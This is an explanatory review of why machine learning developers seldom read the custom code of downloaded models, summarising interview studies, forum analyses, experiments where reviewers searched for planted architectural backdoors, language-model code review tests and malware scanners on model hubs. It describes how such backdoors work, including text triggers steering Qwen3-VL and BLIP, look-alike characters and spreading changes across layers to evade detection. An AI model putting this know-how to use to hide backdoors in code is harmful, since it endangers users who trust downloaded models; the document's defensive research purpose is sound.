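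To find experienced people, the researchers ranked Hugging Face's users by how many models they had published, then contacted the top 50 with paid accounts and the top 50 without. The 12 who took part had each published between 4 and 2,500 models. They described similar routines. They decide whether an existing model could do the job, choose some candidates, fine-tune and test them, and put the best one into use. None of the steps the researchers describe is a check for malicious code.

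Jiang and colleagues quote nobody who worried that loading a model could run a stranger's code. Even the engineers who raised security described other dangers. One wouldn't send sensitive data to Hugging Face's online service, another feared that someone might train a model "with malicious intents", and a third said that missing training records made it hard to know what had produced a model. One reason may be that models that need their own Python files were still rare on the hub in 2022, but pickle files, which can also run code when loaded, were already common.

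### Lack of time

All 12 engineers preferred hub models to models from GitHub, which they found harder to adopt. They didn't think it was worth spending much time understanding the scripts in GitHub projects, and one called Hugging Face's models "plug and play". For these engineers, not having to read code is part of a hub's appeal, and they would lose that convenience if they followed advice to read the modeling file.

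When engineers say they have no time to review model code, they partly mean that it is a low priority. They download several models, fine-tune them and compare the results, which can easily take longer than reading one file. They make time for this because a model that performs badly will embarrass them at work, while spending two hours reading a harmless file gives them nothing to show for it.

Learning what to look for takes time too. Mink, Kaur and colleagues (2023), in *Security is not my field, I’m a stats guy*, interviewed 21 data scientists and data engineers about adversarial machine learning. The term covers attacks that manipulate a model through its inputs or training data, or extract private information from it. One participant had no time to read all the papers a specialist would, and others struggled to keep up with the volume of new research.

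These interviews were not about malicious code in downloads, so they explain inspection habits only indirectly. Their advantage over most security studies is that the researchers recruited participants through Upwork, a freelance marketplace, without mentioning security in the advertisement. The researchers therefore had less reason to fear that only people interested in security would reply.

### Lack of skill

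The engineers in Jiang and colleagues' study could presumably read model code, since all 12 claimed at least intermediate skill in deep learning and software engineering. Spotting an attack is a separate skill, and people in machine learning have few chances to learn it. Nearly half of Mink and colleagues' participants didn't know about adversarial machine learning, and only one had ever implemented a defence against it. Their employers' security training covered topics such as passwords and phishing emails, and none had come across attacks on models in an online course.

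In *I Never Thought About Securing My Machine Learning Systems*, Boenisch, Battis and colleagues (2021) analysed questionnaire answers from 83 practitioners in the second half of 2020. Of these, 65% rated securing their models as important or very important, but 24% had never heard of any of four attacks on models, even though the questionnaire briefly explained each one.

The researchers also gave each person an awareness score based on which attacks and defences they knew. The correlation between this score and how important people considered security was 0.07, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. People who said security mattered knew hardly any more about it than people who didn't. Awareness correlated more strongly with years of machine learning experience (0.36), while level of education made no detectable difference. The sample may well make practitioners look better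 informed than they are, because the introduction said the survey was about security and privacy, and only 94 of the 1,471 people who opened the link finished it.

Some people may also never consider a review because they know too little about machine learning security to see a threat. *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022), a survey of 139 practitioners, found that prior knowledge of the subject influenced how people perceived threats.

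None of Boenisch and colleagues' four attacks involves a malicious payload, so a person could recognise none of them and still know that opening a pickle file can run code. Most of the people Digregorio and colleagues surveyed recognised that danger when a script contained a hint. Practitioners may instead lack the ability to tell harmful code from code that is merely unusual.

### Trust in popular models and known publishers

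Almost all of Jiang and colleagues' interviewees considered popularity important when choosing a model. One said that popularity usually goes along with good maintenance, and another that a model with many downloads could be a good starting point. The engineers also tended to choose models from large companies such as Google and Meta, because these companies clean their data carefully and their models are easy to fine-tune. The engineers may have assumed that models chosen this way would be safe as well as good, but they didn't give safety as a reason.

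Popularity can be evidence that a model is safe if some users read its code. Suppose, using invented figures, that one user in a hundred reads the code closely, and that each of them has a 50% chance of noticing and reporting a malicious payload. If 1,000 people have already used a malicious model, the chance that nobody has reported it is less than 1%. If only ten people have used it, the chance is about 95%. Relying on other users can therefore make sense for an old and popular model, but makes very little sense for a new one.

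If everyone relies on a high download count instead of reviewing the code, the count offers no protection, because it shows only that other people trusted it too. It also doesn't protect against later changes to the files.

Jiang and colleagues' measurements of the hub, based largely on a copy from August 2022, give further reasons for caution. The ninth most downloaded model, a version of the language model SpanBERT, had 6.9 million downloads a month but no model card, the page on which publishers document their models. Hugging Face had verified the identity of only 199 of 6,243 organisations (3.2%), so users often couldn't easily tell a well-known publisher from an imitator. Anyone with permission to edit one of an organisation's models could edit all of them, so users who trusted an organisation were relying on every one of those people and on the security of their accounts.

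### The belief that somebody else has checked

For *Adversarial Machine Learning*, Kumar and colleagues (2020) interviewed a developer and a security specialist at each of 28 organisations. Many of the security specialists expected the algorithms in frameworks such as Keras and PyTorch to already be secure against attacks on machine learning. One respondent, whose organisation bought machine learning as a service, expected the provider to supply robust algorithms.

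That expectation is more reasonable for a paid service, where the customer has a contract, than for a public hub where anyone can upload a model. But people seem to extend it to hubs. Digregorio and colleagues found that almost three quarters of their participants felt more comfortable loading a model from a hub that uses security tools.

Siddiq and colleagues describe how trust can become circular. Users trust the hub's interface and default settings, the hub trusts publishers to follow safe practices, and publishers depend on the hub to verify and isolate code. If each party leaves the checking to another, nobody may check the code. This is the researchers' analysis of how the system works, and they didn't measure how many people think this way.

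Relying on a colleague has similar problems. Of Mink and colleagues' 21 participants, only one, who worked in defence, reported having colleagues who specialised in machine learning security. Another thought their colleagues knew as little about the subject as they did.

People can also believe they have already done the checking themselves. In *Mental Models of Adversarial Machine Learning* (2021), Bieringer and colleagues interviewed 15 people who work on machine learning in industry. Nine believed they already had techniques in place that worked as defences. These techniques were often an ordinary part of building the model, and the interviewees didn't connect them with security. Something similar may happen with downloaded models. Two thirds of the respondents in Liu and colleagues' survey test a model's accuracy, and they could easily take a good result as a sign that the model is safe.

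### Security as somebody else's job

One of Mink and colleagues' participants considered computer science and cybersecurity "completely separate fields". Companies often reinforce this view. Several participants didn't know who was responsible for defending their models, and machine learning teams had little contact with security teams. All 28 organisations in Kumar and colleagues' study said the security of AI systems was important to their business, but only six were ready to assign staff to adversarial machine learning. Employees who ignore AI security may be following their employer's priorities.

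Others think an attacker has nothing to gain from their work. The respondent whose words became the title of Boenisch and colleagues' paper explained that the systems were for research, not production. One of Bieringer and colleagues' interviewees couldn't see how an attacker would benefit. This makes sense for attacks that trick a model into giving wrong answers, since nobody gains much by fooling a student's experiment. An attacker who plants a malicious payload wants the computer and the passwords on it and may not care what the model is for, so the reasoning is much weaker there.

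Most of these interviews are at least three years old, and newer ones cover other subjects. *From Preventive to Reactive*, a 2026 study of developers who use AI coding assistants, draws on 15 interviews. Its list of interview themes includes uncertainty about who is accountable for AI-generated code, reliance on the team's processes, and putting deadlines ahead of security. These resemble the older explanations, but other themes cover developers who accept personal responsibility and developers who have become more aware of security. The list doesn't show which attitude is more common. Code from an assistant also differs from a stranger's model because there is no publisher who might be trying to deceive the user.

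Participants at an industry meeting on supply-chain security in September 2025 said that organisations find it hard to choose third-party models they can trust (*S3C2 Summit 2025-09*, 2026). People who attend such a meeting are probably more concerned about the problem than most.

Interviews are good at uncovering reasons that a survey might not list, but they can't show how common each reason is. Jiang and colleagues stopped recruiting because no new themes had appeared after seven interviews, which suggests they had found most of the reasons that participants like theirs would give. But the fact that three of their 12 participants worried about security doesn't mean that a quarter of all users do. People also tend to prefer respectable explanations, such as "I had no time" rather than "I didn't care".

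### What developers write about trust_remote_code

Siddiq and colleagues looked at what developers write when no researcher is asking them questions. They searched GitHub, Stack Overflow and the Hugging Face forums for `trust_remote_code` and for `trust_repo`, a similar setting in PyTorch Hub. The search returned more than 13,000 issues (bug reports and requests) and more than 4,000 pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code) on GitHub alone, so the researchers kept only those with one of the terms in the title. They then removed posts that merely mentioned a setting, for example in a pasted piece of code. That left 612 posts:

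- 297 GitHub pull requests (48.5%)
- 222 GitHub issues (36.3%)
- 39 Hugging Face discussions (6.4%)
- 27 GitHub discussions (4.4%)
- 27 Stack Overflow posts (4.4%)

Two researchers independently judged which posts were relevant, and a more senior researcher settled their disagreements. The pair's Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.50. For example, if two people would agree on half of the posts by chance, they would need to agree on three quarters to reach that score. Agreement was only moderate, so another team might have kept a noticeably different set of posts.

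The researchers then used open coding, labelling the ideas in each post without a fixed list and then grouping the labels into six categories.

| Category | What developers write about |
|---|---|
| Compatibility and integration | Models that fail to load, hosting services that restrict outside code, conflicts between library versions |
| Wish to avoid remote code | Refusing to turn the setting on, or looking for ways around it |
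| Official support | Asking for a model's code to become part of the main library, worrying about long-term maintenance |
| Misconceptions and confusion | Wrong ideas about what the setting does |
| Security and trust | Fear of malicious code, uncertainty about which files run and who has verified them |
| Usability and documentation | Unclear error messages, not knowing where to put the setting |

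Several of these categories are about getting a model to work, which fits what Jiang and colleagues heard in their interviews. But some of the developers who posted think hard about the danger and refuse to run outside code.

Some people who avoid the setting copy a repository, download its files and edit them by hand. Because they have opened the files, they are more likely than most to notice something odd. But copying the files doesn't make the code safe, and if they run it from their own folder without reading it, they are still running the publisher's code.

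These misunderstandings can make a review seem unnecessary. A user who thinks that `trust_remote_code` only lets the library load descriptive information won't expect any code to review. Others think that turning on the setting also pins the revision, or that pinning a revision turns on the setting. Those who make the first mistake may read one version of the code and unknowingly run another. Some users also assume that the setting works the same way for every model and framework, so what they learn about one may mislead them about another.

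Nobody writes forum posts to please a researcher, but the posts come mostly from people with a problem to solve. A developer who turns the setting on, gets a working model and never thinks about it again has no reason to post, and may be the most typical user. Pull requests, which make up almost half of the collection, come from people who contribute to software projects and probably know more than the average user. The number of posts about malicious code therefore doesn't measure the share of developers who fear it.

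### Whether skipping the review is reasonable

Someone who skips the review may be making a sensible choice. Reading a modeling file always takes time, and most models are presumably harmless. Suppose that reading takes two hours, which the user values at $150 in total, that one in 10,000 of the models they might download is malicious, and that reading exposes half of all attacks. Preventing one attack would then take an average of 20,000 readings, or $3 million of users' time. Reading is worthwhile only if a successful attack would do at least that much damage, which is far more than most individuals could lose from a laptop.

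The result depends heavily on the share of malicious models, which is hard to know. When Jiang and colleagues checked, Hugging Face's antivirus scanner had flagged no models, but it looked for conventional malware and could have missed other attacks. The risk also varies from model to model. If one in 100 copies from unknown accounts were malicious, reading the code of one would be worthwhile when an attack would cost $30,000. So even on this argument, a user should read the code of some models. One of Jiang and colleagues' interviewees avoided any model with a "weird architecture", however good its advertised results. This is easier than reading code and also reduces the risk, because such models are the most likely to need the publisher's own code.

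The calculation changes again when other people bear the loss. On a work computer, malicious code may reach the employer's servers and customers' data. Suppose an attack would cost the employee $2,000 in lost time and the company $5 million. With the original odds, reading the file is worth 10 cents to the employee and $250 to the company. Skipping it can therefore be reasonable for the employee but bad for the company. One careful reading can also protect every colleague who uses the same version, so it is worth more to a company than to someone working alone.

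Sometimes a developer who runs malicious code without reading it loses almost nothing. On average, the training-code attack by Chen and Pattabiraman identified more than 99% of the records in a model's training data while wrongly identifying one in 1,000 other records, and it reduced the model's accuracy by less than one percentage point. If the records came from a clinic's patients, an attacker could learn who had been treated there. The developer would still have a model that worked well and passed the usual privacy tests, but the patients would be harmed.

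Harm can also spread when people build new models from a compromised one. Three of Jiang and colleagues' interviewees said they fine-tune models every day, and the researchers point out that an attack could therefore take effect quickly. An architectural backdoor is especially worrying here because it can survive retraining.

The argument that reviewing code isn't worth the time justifies skipping the review better than it explains why people skip it. The interviewees don't describe weighing the harm from an attack against two hours of reading, and many hadn't thought about attacks on models at all. But they did respond to other people's demands. For example, one of Mink and colleagues' participants took courses and earned certificates because large clients wanted evidence that the company protected their data. However, participants doubted that clients knew enough about attacks on machine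 learning to ask for protection against them.

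## Whether reviewers find malicious model code when they look

Two research teams planted architectural backdoors (hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers) in ordinary model code and asked people to review it. Participants missed most of the backdoors, even after a warning. Both experiments were very small, and neither tested whether people notice cruder attacks, such as code that steals files.

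### Choosing between two models

For the first experiment, reported in *Architectural Neural Backdoors from First Principles*, Langford, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) recruited 11 people from a university computer science department: five undergraduates, one graduate student, and five PhD candidates in fields related to machine learning. They published the final version at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2025. The counts for each model come from the 2024 preprint.

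In the first part, nobody mentioned backdoors. Participants saw the Python code of two image models in PyCharm, a common code editor, and had one minute to look at each. They then told an interviewer which they preferred and why. Each participant did this five times, for 55 choices in total across all participants. In 36 of these, one of the two models contained a backdoor, and participants preferred that model 12 times (33%).

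If the backdoors made no difference and the models were otherwise equally attractive, people should have picked the backdoored one about half the time. They may have picked it less often because of the architectures, not because they sensed that something was wrong. Each pair consisted of two different architectures, and people had strong preferences between them. All seven people who compared a backdoored MobileNetV2 with a clean MNASNet chose MNASNet, but all ten who compared MobileNetV3 with ViT chose ViT, even though both of those models were clean.

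The participants' reasons also suggest that the backdoors had little influence on their choices. Of the 36 choices, eight were based on coding style, and in ten the person had no real preference. Five were based on suspicion, and four of those favored the clean model, which is weak evidence that at least one participant noticed something. But according to Langford and colleagues, the few people who commented on a backdoor usually ignored it because they took it for a part of the network they didn't really understand.

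### Searching after a warning

The researchers then explained what architectural backdoors do and said the models might contain them. Participants had two minutes per model to point out anything suspicious. They did 55 reviews, 30 of backdoored models and 25 of clean ones. The table shows the results for the backdoored models. A reviewer could find the backdoor and also suspect a harmless part of the same file.

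| Backdoored model | Reviews | Found the backdoor | Suspected a harmless part |
|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNetV2 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| ConvNeXt | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| MobileNetV2 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| SwinTransformer | 6 | 1 | 3 |
| GoogLeNet | 8 | 1 | 4 |
| AlexNet | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 30 | 11 | 17 |

The preprint's abstract gives a detection rate of 37%, which matches 11 out of 30. The table prints a total of 10 finds beside that percentage, although its rows add up to 11. The text gives the result as backdoors identified in "10 out of 55 cases", or 18%, but that denominator includes 25 reviews of clean models, which had no backdoor to find. For the 30 reviews of backdoored models, the detection rate is 33% or 37%, depending on which count is right.

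The text also gives a "misidentification rate" of 74% without explaining it. This seems to be the share of suspicions that were wrong, 29 of 39. The table's printed totals are 10 correct suspicions, 19 mistaken ones in backdoored models and 10 mistaken ones in clean models. The 19 is also doubtful, because the rows add up to 17. These errors don't change the general result.

The differences between the models matter more. Reviewers found the backdoor in 8 of 11 reviews of EfficientNetV2 and ConvNeXt, but in only 3 of 19 reviews of the other four models. A different mix could easily have produced an overall rate of 20% or 60%.

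In SwinTransformer, the researchers replaced some letters with identical-looking ones from other alphabets, so that what looked like one variable was several. PyCharm displayed a warning about the unusual characters, but only one reviewer in six found the backdoor. The backdoor in GoogLeNet responded to a pattern in the network's output, not in the image, and one reviewer in eight found it.

Participants had little confidence in about half of their correct backdoor identifications, so they confidently identified a backdoor in only about one in six reviews of a backdoored model. A reviewer with only a vague doubt about one line might well use the model anyway.

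### A second experiment with larger models

In *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering*, Briglia, Maljkovic and colleagues (2026) repeated the procedure with models that process both images and text. They recruited 14 machine learning practitioners: one master's student, ten PhD students and three people from industry.

Each participant received four files: a clean and a backdoored version of the code for each of two models, Qwen3-VL and BLIP. The backdoor checked the user's text for a trigger and, if it found one, shifted the model's internal numbers towards an answer the attacker wanted. The changes made up 1% to 1.5% of each backdoored file, and the researchers wrote them in the style of the surrounding code.

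Participants first had 15 minutes to look through the files and choose their preferred version of each model, again without being told about backdoors. Eight of the 14 preferred the backdoored Qwen3-VL file, and ten preferred the backdoored BLIP file. They talked about coding style, how the imports were organised, how modular the code seemed and what features it appeared to add, but nobody raised a security concern.

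This is a better test of preference than the first experiment because the two files in each pair differed only in the backdoor. The result suggests that the backdoor didn't put people off, and a few may even have mistaken it for a useful feature. It doesn't show that people prefer backdoored code, because random choices would produce a split at least as uneven as ten to four about 18% of the time.

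The researchers then told participants that there might be an architectural backdoor, described roughly how it would behave, and gave them five more minutes. One person found the backdoor in Qwen3-VL, and nobody found the one in BLIP. Each of the 14 participants had two backdoors to find, so the group found 1 of a possible 28 (3.6%). The share of participants who found a backdoor was 1 in 14 (7%), with a 95% Wilson interval from 1% to 31%.

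Participants could also compare the backdoored version with the clean one, which few users can do. A file-comparison tool would have listed every changed line within seconds, but Briglia and colleagues don't report whether anyone used one. A participant who did would still have had to decide which version was the original and whether the extra lines were a feature or an attack.

### What people wrongly suspected

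Langford and colleagues found that reviewers suspected harmless code in 10 of the 25 reviews of clean models. A company that rejected every file one of these reviewers suspected would lose 40% of its clean models and still accept some malicious ones.

Participants most often suspected a standard piece of code that downloads trained weights from an outside link, then code that rescales an image using fixed numbers. They also pointed to how a model sets its starting weights, its use of random numbers and the arguments passed to functions. The largest category in the preprint's detailed breakdown is techniques that the participant didn't recognise, with 11 of 38 mentions.

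Briglia and colleagues' participants made similar mistakes, marking standard operations and unfamiliar building blocks as suspicious. Unfamiliarity is a poor sign of malicious code in machine learning because new models are expected to contain new components. Even the code for well-known models can look odd. The code for MobileNetV3, a popular compact image model, includes a long table of unexplained numbers, many of which probably come from an automated search for an efficient design.

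Some participants guessed wrong about which weakness the researchers had planted but noticed another possible one. An outside link could deliver backdoored weights, and researchers have shown that image rescaling can be a route for attacks.

### How much the experiments prove

Neither team claims to have measured how often practitioners in general find backdoors. Langford and colleagues describe their results as anecdotal evidence, and Briglia and colleagues call theirs qualitative. The studies had only 11 and 14 participants, so one unusually alert person can move the result by several percentage points. The 30 reviews in the first experiment came from the same few people, so they provide less information than reviews from 30 different people would.

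Participants only had time to skim the code. The backdoor in Qwen3-VL consists of about 19 lines, which the researchers put at less than 1.5% of the code, so the file must have more than 1,200 lines. Reading both versions would have taken the full 20 minutes at more than two lines a second, leaving no time for BLIP. A careful reader with more time would presumably do better, but the Rust developers whom Hamer and colleagues surveyed most often described their own reviews as skimming too.

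Both teams also built the backdoors they tested, and Langford and colleagues deliberately made theirs hard to detect. Researchers who want to show that an attack is dangerous have a reason to choose difficult examples, but real attackers do too, and they can try several versions and publish the least noticeable one.

The lack of security specialists is a more serious gap. Most participants were students, and neither team describes any of them as a professional code auditor. An auditor might recognise a suspicious structure that a machine learning student would take for an ordinary layer, but might also know less about neural networks. These experiments can't show which kind of knowledge matters more.

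Other parts of the design made the task easier than it would be in practice. Briglia and colleagues point out that their participants received only the relevant files, whereas a real user might have to find them in a whole repository and its dependencies. After the warning, participants in both experiments also knew what kind of attack to look for, and at least half of the files they reviewed contained one. A developer who inspects downloads at work will probably read many clean files in a row, which makes it hard to stay alert.

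The results from reviewers who weren't warned are probably the most relevant to ordinary use, because most people who download a model have no particular reason to suspect it. The exact percentages deserve little weight, but the experiments make it doubtful that a machine learning practitioner who skims a modeling file would reliably notice a well-hidden architectural backdoor.

### A better way to read

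A reviewer can check some parts of the code more closely than others. Langford and colleagues argue that an attacker who doesn't know the final weights can detect a trigger only in data whose meaning is clear without them, such as the raw input, the model's output or the result of a layer whose weights never change. Only a few parts of a typical network handle such data directly, so the reviewer can follow the data from those points and check that nothing unexpected happens to it.

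If a model passes a photograph through 50 layers, its code should normally use the original photograph only once, at the start. A reviewer who sees the code use it again near the end should ask why. This method might also have helped Briglia and colleagues' participants, because the backdoor they were looking for read the user's text directly and then changed numbers deeper in the network. Neither team taught participants the method, so how much it would improve their results is unknown.

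Drawing the network as a diagram can also reveal an extra path. But Langford and colleagues found that part of YOLOv5, a clean and widely used model, looks a lot like a backdoor in such a diagram. The popular drawing tool torchviz shows only the parts of a network that have adjustable weights, so it leaves out most architectural backdoors.

Briglia and colleagues instead built a program that tracks how a model's internal numbers change from layer to layer while it runs. It detected 92.4% of the triggered inputs to BLIP and wrongly flagged 9.9% of clean ones. For Qwen3-VL, it detected all 500 triggered inputs and wrongly flagged 2.6% of clean ones. The program did far better than the human reviewers, but at a different task. It reacts only when someone uses the trigger, so it can't be used to check beforehand whether a file is safe. The researchers acknowledge that an attacker could make the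 change less obvious by spreading it across several layers.

### Language models as reviewers

Another option is to have a language model read the code. On 21 January 2024, Langford and colleagues gave the six backdoored files from their experiment to two free chatbots, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and Google's Bard. They asked three questions, each more specific than the last:

- whether anything in the code was suspicious
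- whether the chatbot could identify a backdoor
- whether anything could be an architectural backdoor, after a definition and an example

Bard identified three of the six backdoors when asked the first question, and its answers about the other three contained useful hints. It again identified three when asked the second question, but gave a useful hint about only one of the others. The third question included extra help, but Bard identified only two backdoors and twice refused to answer. GPT-3.5 found almost nothing. It pointed out the look-alike letters once, but suggested that they might be a typing error.

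Bard was the only language model to do better than the human reviewers. It found three out of six, or 50%, compared with their 37%, but one more miss would have put it at 33%. The preprint's abstract nevertheless states that language models "outperform humans" at this task. Bard also raised false alarms when given two clean models. In answer to the first question, it mentioned five harmless parts of one and four of the other.

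The test is nearly three years old, and language models have become much better at understanding code since, so its results are a poor guide to what a developer could expect from an AI reviewer today. Briglia and colleagues didn't test any AI reviewers on their backdoors.

A useful new test would have to include clean files, because without them a reviewer that called every file malicious would get a perfect score. For a pilot study, *MalTotal* (2026) gave a language model samples of malicious code in five programming languages but no harmless code, because the aim was to test whether the model could understand what an attack does. The paper also notes that the model wasn't the best available.

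Ali and Case (2026), in *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, give a language model a more limited job. Their tool, ModelShield, runs a model in isolation and records its requests to the operating system. The language model searches these records for new signs of an attack, and an expert reviews each suggestion before the researchers add it to the tool's detection rules. A false alarm from the language model therefore takes some of the expert's time but doesn't block anyone's model.

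### Why crude payloads are different

The low detection rates apply to backdoors made from the same arithmetic as the rest of the network. A malicious payload is easier to spot, because a developer can search a Python file for commands that start programs or contact servers in a few seconds, without understanding the architecture.

Langford and colleagues excluded such attacks by assuming that the victim had already checked the file for obvious problems and would run the model in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a program can do to the rest of the computer. Their participants' most common mistake suggests that people might do fairly well against a crude payload. With only two minutes per file, several participants flagged harmless code that fetched something from an outside address, and a payload that downloads a second program could look quite similar.

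Studies of ordinary software packages provide some indirect evidence. For *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?* (2026), three experts with PhDs in software supply-chain security reviewed 7,787 npm packages that earlier datasets had labelled malicious. npm is the main public collection of JavaScript packages. Two tools first located code that handled sensitive resources, such as running programs and stored data, and the experts judged only that code. All three agreed on 97.4% of the packages, and they rejected the malicious label for 1,367.

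The three experts spent about 287 hours in total, or just over two minutes per package between them. That is fast, but they didn't have to find the suspicious code themselves. Their agreement doesn't show that they were right, because three people with the same training can make the same mistakes and the researchers had no independent record of which packages were malicious.

Other studies have also had people check what a program had already flagged. The detector in *MalGuard* (2025) flagged 144 of 64,348 new packages on PyPI, Python's public package collection. Two researchers reviewed these separately, then a security specialist from industry checked all the packages that still looked suspicious. They confirmed 113 as malicious. Most of the 31 false alarms were test packages that used commands common in attacks but did nothing harmful. The detector in *One Detector Fits All* (2025) examined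 about 2,500 packages a day and left four or five for a person to check, roughly half of them malicious.

In both cases, the reviewers saw only what the detector had selected, so the results can't show how many attacks a person would find unaided. Automated detection has also made progress against some backdoors in ordinary code. *Not In My Git Yard* (2026) reports that a tool called Lily caught 90% of malicious changes as developers submitted them, with false alarms on 0.2% of harmless ones. Lily caught 83% when it compared finished releases, with false alarms on 4.3%.

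Malicious model files are harder for a person to check than packages, because a payload inside a pickle isn't ordinary readable text. Recent tests on such files have compared scanners. *DITTO* (2026) compares a new scanner with three existing ones on 1,051 pickle-based models, 92 of them malicious. Ali and Case ran ModelShield on 145,000 models from three hubs and found 41 malicious ones, all on Hugging Face. Four existing scanners caught 29%, 56%, 80% and 93% of these. These rates cover only the malicious models that ModelShield detected, so the scanners' true rates could be higher or lower.

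None of these studies hid a crude payload in a modeling file and asked people to find it. Most developers who read the whole file could probably find a payload in plain Python, but they may miss a disguised one. One of the 41 models opened a connection that could let an attacker control the user's computer. It stayed on Hugging Face for three days before anyone detected it, and by then it had 108 downloads. Some of those were probably automated, and it is unknown how many people looked at the file first.

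## What developers do in public code and on model hubs

Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, searched public GitHub projects for the names of 16,977 Hugging Face models that a security scanner had flagged. They found 3,757 of them (22.1%), in 21,313 places across 5,040 repositories. They also looked at how developers load these models and found no sign that anyone checks them first.

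This is the most direct large-scale evidence so far of what developers actually do, but what it shows depends on what counts as a flag, a use and a check.

### What the flags cover

The list of models comes from Insights DB, a public database run by Protect AI, one of the companies whose scanners Hugging Face uses. As of January 2026, the database covered files that can run code when opened, architectural backdoors, and runtime threats (unsafe operations or hidden code that run when the model computes an answer).

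Many of the flagged models are probably harmless, although Nguyen and colleagues call them all "vulnerable". The most common one, which appears in 976 places across 350 repositories, is a tiny model that Hugging Face made for testing software. Another is Ultralytics' own copy of YOLO11, a popular model for detecting objects in images. Protect AI's scanner also raised false alarms in Digregorio and colleagues' test.

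A rough comparison suggests that few flagged models are attacks. According to figures that Digregorio and colleagues cite, Protect AI had scanned 1.41 million repositories by April 2025 and found unsafe or suspicious features in 51,700 models, or about 4%. Ali and Case found 41 malicious models among 145,000, or about 0.03%. The collections and methods differ, but even if Ali and Case missed nine out of ten attacks, more than 90% of flagged models would not be malicious. In one passage, Nguyen and colleagues describe flagged models as "confirmed malicious artifacts", but a flag alone does not confirm that a model is malicious.

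### How the researchers traced the models

Nguyen and colleagues searched GitHub for each model's exact name. This search can count programs that list a model as an option but never load it, and it misses programs that assemble the name from pieces while running. The true number of uses could therefore be higher or lower than 21,313.

A line of code may also have been written before the model it names was flagged. Researchers can't tell from the 22.1% figure whether warnings deter developers, because it isn't compared with how often similar unflagged models appear in public code.

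Flagged models also spread in ways that hide the warning. Apart from test models, the most widely used is a sentiment classifier with about 655,000 downloads, which Protect AI flagged because its weights are in a pickle file. It appears in 449 repositories and 82 Spaces (web applications hosted by Hugging Face). It has been fine-tuned into 24 new models, only four of which have moved to safetensors. In total, the researchers found flagged models in 1,239 Spaces and identified 419 models fine-tuned from flagged ones. They also found 185 software packages, mostly containers, from projects that mention flagged models. A container bundles a program with everything it needs to run, so someone who runs one may never see the page of the model inside it.

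### The search for checks

To see how developers use the models, Nguyen and colleagues narrowed the collection to 1,156 Python files from 817 repositories, leaving out test files. The analysis had three main steps:

1. They replaced the name of every flagged model with the same marker.
2. They turned each file into a graph that links pieces of code when one passes data to another or decides whether it runs.
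3. For each machine-learning framework, they had a program find the 50 most common arrangements of code around the marker.

Removing duplicates and fragments of larger patterns left 195 patterns. In most, the developer passes the model's name to a loading or download function, either directly or through a variable. In a few, the name goes through a function the developer wrote. In others, the program loads the model only under some condition, such as when there is no saved copy on the disk. None of the patterns checks the publisher's identity or compares the file with a known fingerprint.

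The method is good at finding common habits but bad at finding rare ones. If one project in 50 verified its model files, that check might never appear in the results. The researchers also removed most text values from the graphs before searching. A developer who pins a revision usually writes the commit's identifier as a text value, so this step may have removed that precaution from the data. The results show that validation isn't a common part of the code around these models, but, as Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge, they don't mean it is entirely absent.

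A second analysis covered 554 places where a program loads a flagged model in a way that could affect security. In 272, the developer used a function that, according to the researchers, has no safeguard against dangerous pickles. In another 261, the developer omitted or disabled an available safeguard.

However, the researchers counted some calls as unsafe because they left out a protective setting, not because they turned it off. These included 16 Keras loading calls that didn't mention `safe_mode` and transformers calls that didn't ask for safetensors. Both libraries now use these protections by default where possible, so some of these developers were better protected than the total suggests, perhaps without knowing it.

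`trust_remote_code=True` is the clearest evidence of a deliberate choice, because the setting is off by default. The researchers found it in 48 transformers loading calls, which can be in at most 48 of the collection's 470 transformers files, so about 90% or more of those files didn't use the setting with a flagged model. The setting has no effect if the model repository contains no code of its own, but unless the developer pins a revision, the publisher can add code later.

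### How often there is code to read

Siddiq and colleagues measured how many repositories on five model hubs come with custom code. They counted a repository if it had a tag for custom code or contained a Python file whose name suggested custom code, such as one starting with `modeling_`. This count probably includes some repositories whose code isn't needed to load the model. They also counted every repository on OpenMMLab, which has its own loading library.

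They then narrowed 128,487 Python files to the 67,009 that could run during loading and scanned those with four tools. Bandit, Semgrep and CodeQL check for insecure programming, and YARA checks for signatures of known malware. The last four columns of the table show the share of custom-code repositories in which each tool found something.

| Hub | Repositories with custom code | Bandit | Semgrep | CodeQL | YARA |
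|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 36,697 of 2,107,935 (1.7%) | 7.7% | 4.6% | 5.2% | 7.0% |
| OpenCSG | 6,165 of 192,556 (3.2%) | 31.9% | 4.5% | 0.5% | 0.4% |
| ModelScope | 3,193 of 68,736 (4.6%) | 6.7% | 15.9% | 5.0% | 6.3% |
| OpenMMLab | 16 of 16 | 75.0% | 12.5% | none | 75.0% |
| PyTorch Hub | 26 of 26 | 46.2% | 38.5% | none | 11.5% |

The second column helps interpret the survey answers. More than 98% of Hugging Face repositories have no custom code, so developers who say they don't usually read a model's code may rarely download any. But this percentage counts repositories rather than downloads, and one popular model can reach more people than thousands of obscure ones. The number of new repositories with custom code has also grown, from fewer than 100 a month in late 2022 to 4,898 in April 2025.

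The tools' percentages look worse than the findings behind them. On Hugging Face, 78% of Bandit's findings were `assert` statements, ordinary lines that stop a program when a condition isn't met. On each of the three hubs where CodeQL found anything, more than 95% of its alerts were about comparisons whose timing could reveal a secret. Siddiq and colleagues see these as a sign of poor security habits, but many could also be false alarms, perhaps because code for language models is full of variables called "token", which in security often means a kind of password.

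Semgrep's findings are more serious. About 65% of the weaknesses it classified on Hugging Face involved unsafe loading of stored data, such as pickle files. Most probably come from careless programming by publishers, but they mean a harmless modeling file may load a second, dangerous file.

YARA found little that looks like an attack. On Hugging Face, 83% of its matches were for a file format used in 3D design, and many of the others were for code that checks whether it is running on a virtual machine. Malware sometimes uses this check to hide from researchers, but ordinary programs also run it. Siddiq and colleagues found no clear evidence of embedded malware in these matches. YARA's signatures only match attacks that someone has already described, so the code could still contain new ones.

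In Hugging Face repositories, Bandit found 3,803 cases of code that downloads something else from the hub without an integrity check. Even someone who reads all of that code can't know what it will download later, because the files on the hub can change.

### Which hubs warn users

As of October 2025, Hugging Face gave the most warnings. It showed a notice on models that need `trust_remote_code=True` and labelled files with their scan results. But the example code on a model's page, which many people presumably copy, had no warning beside the setting.

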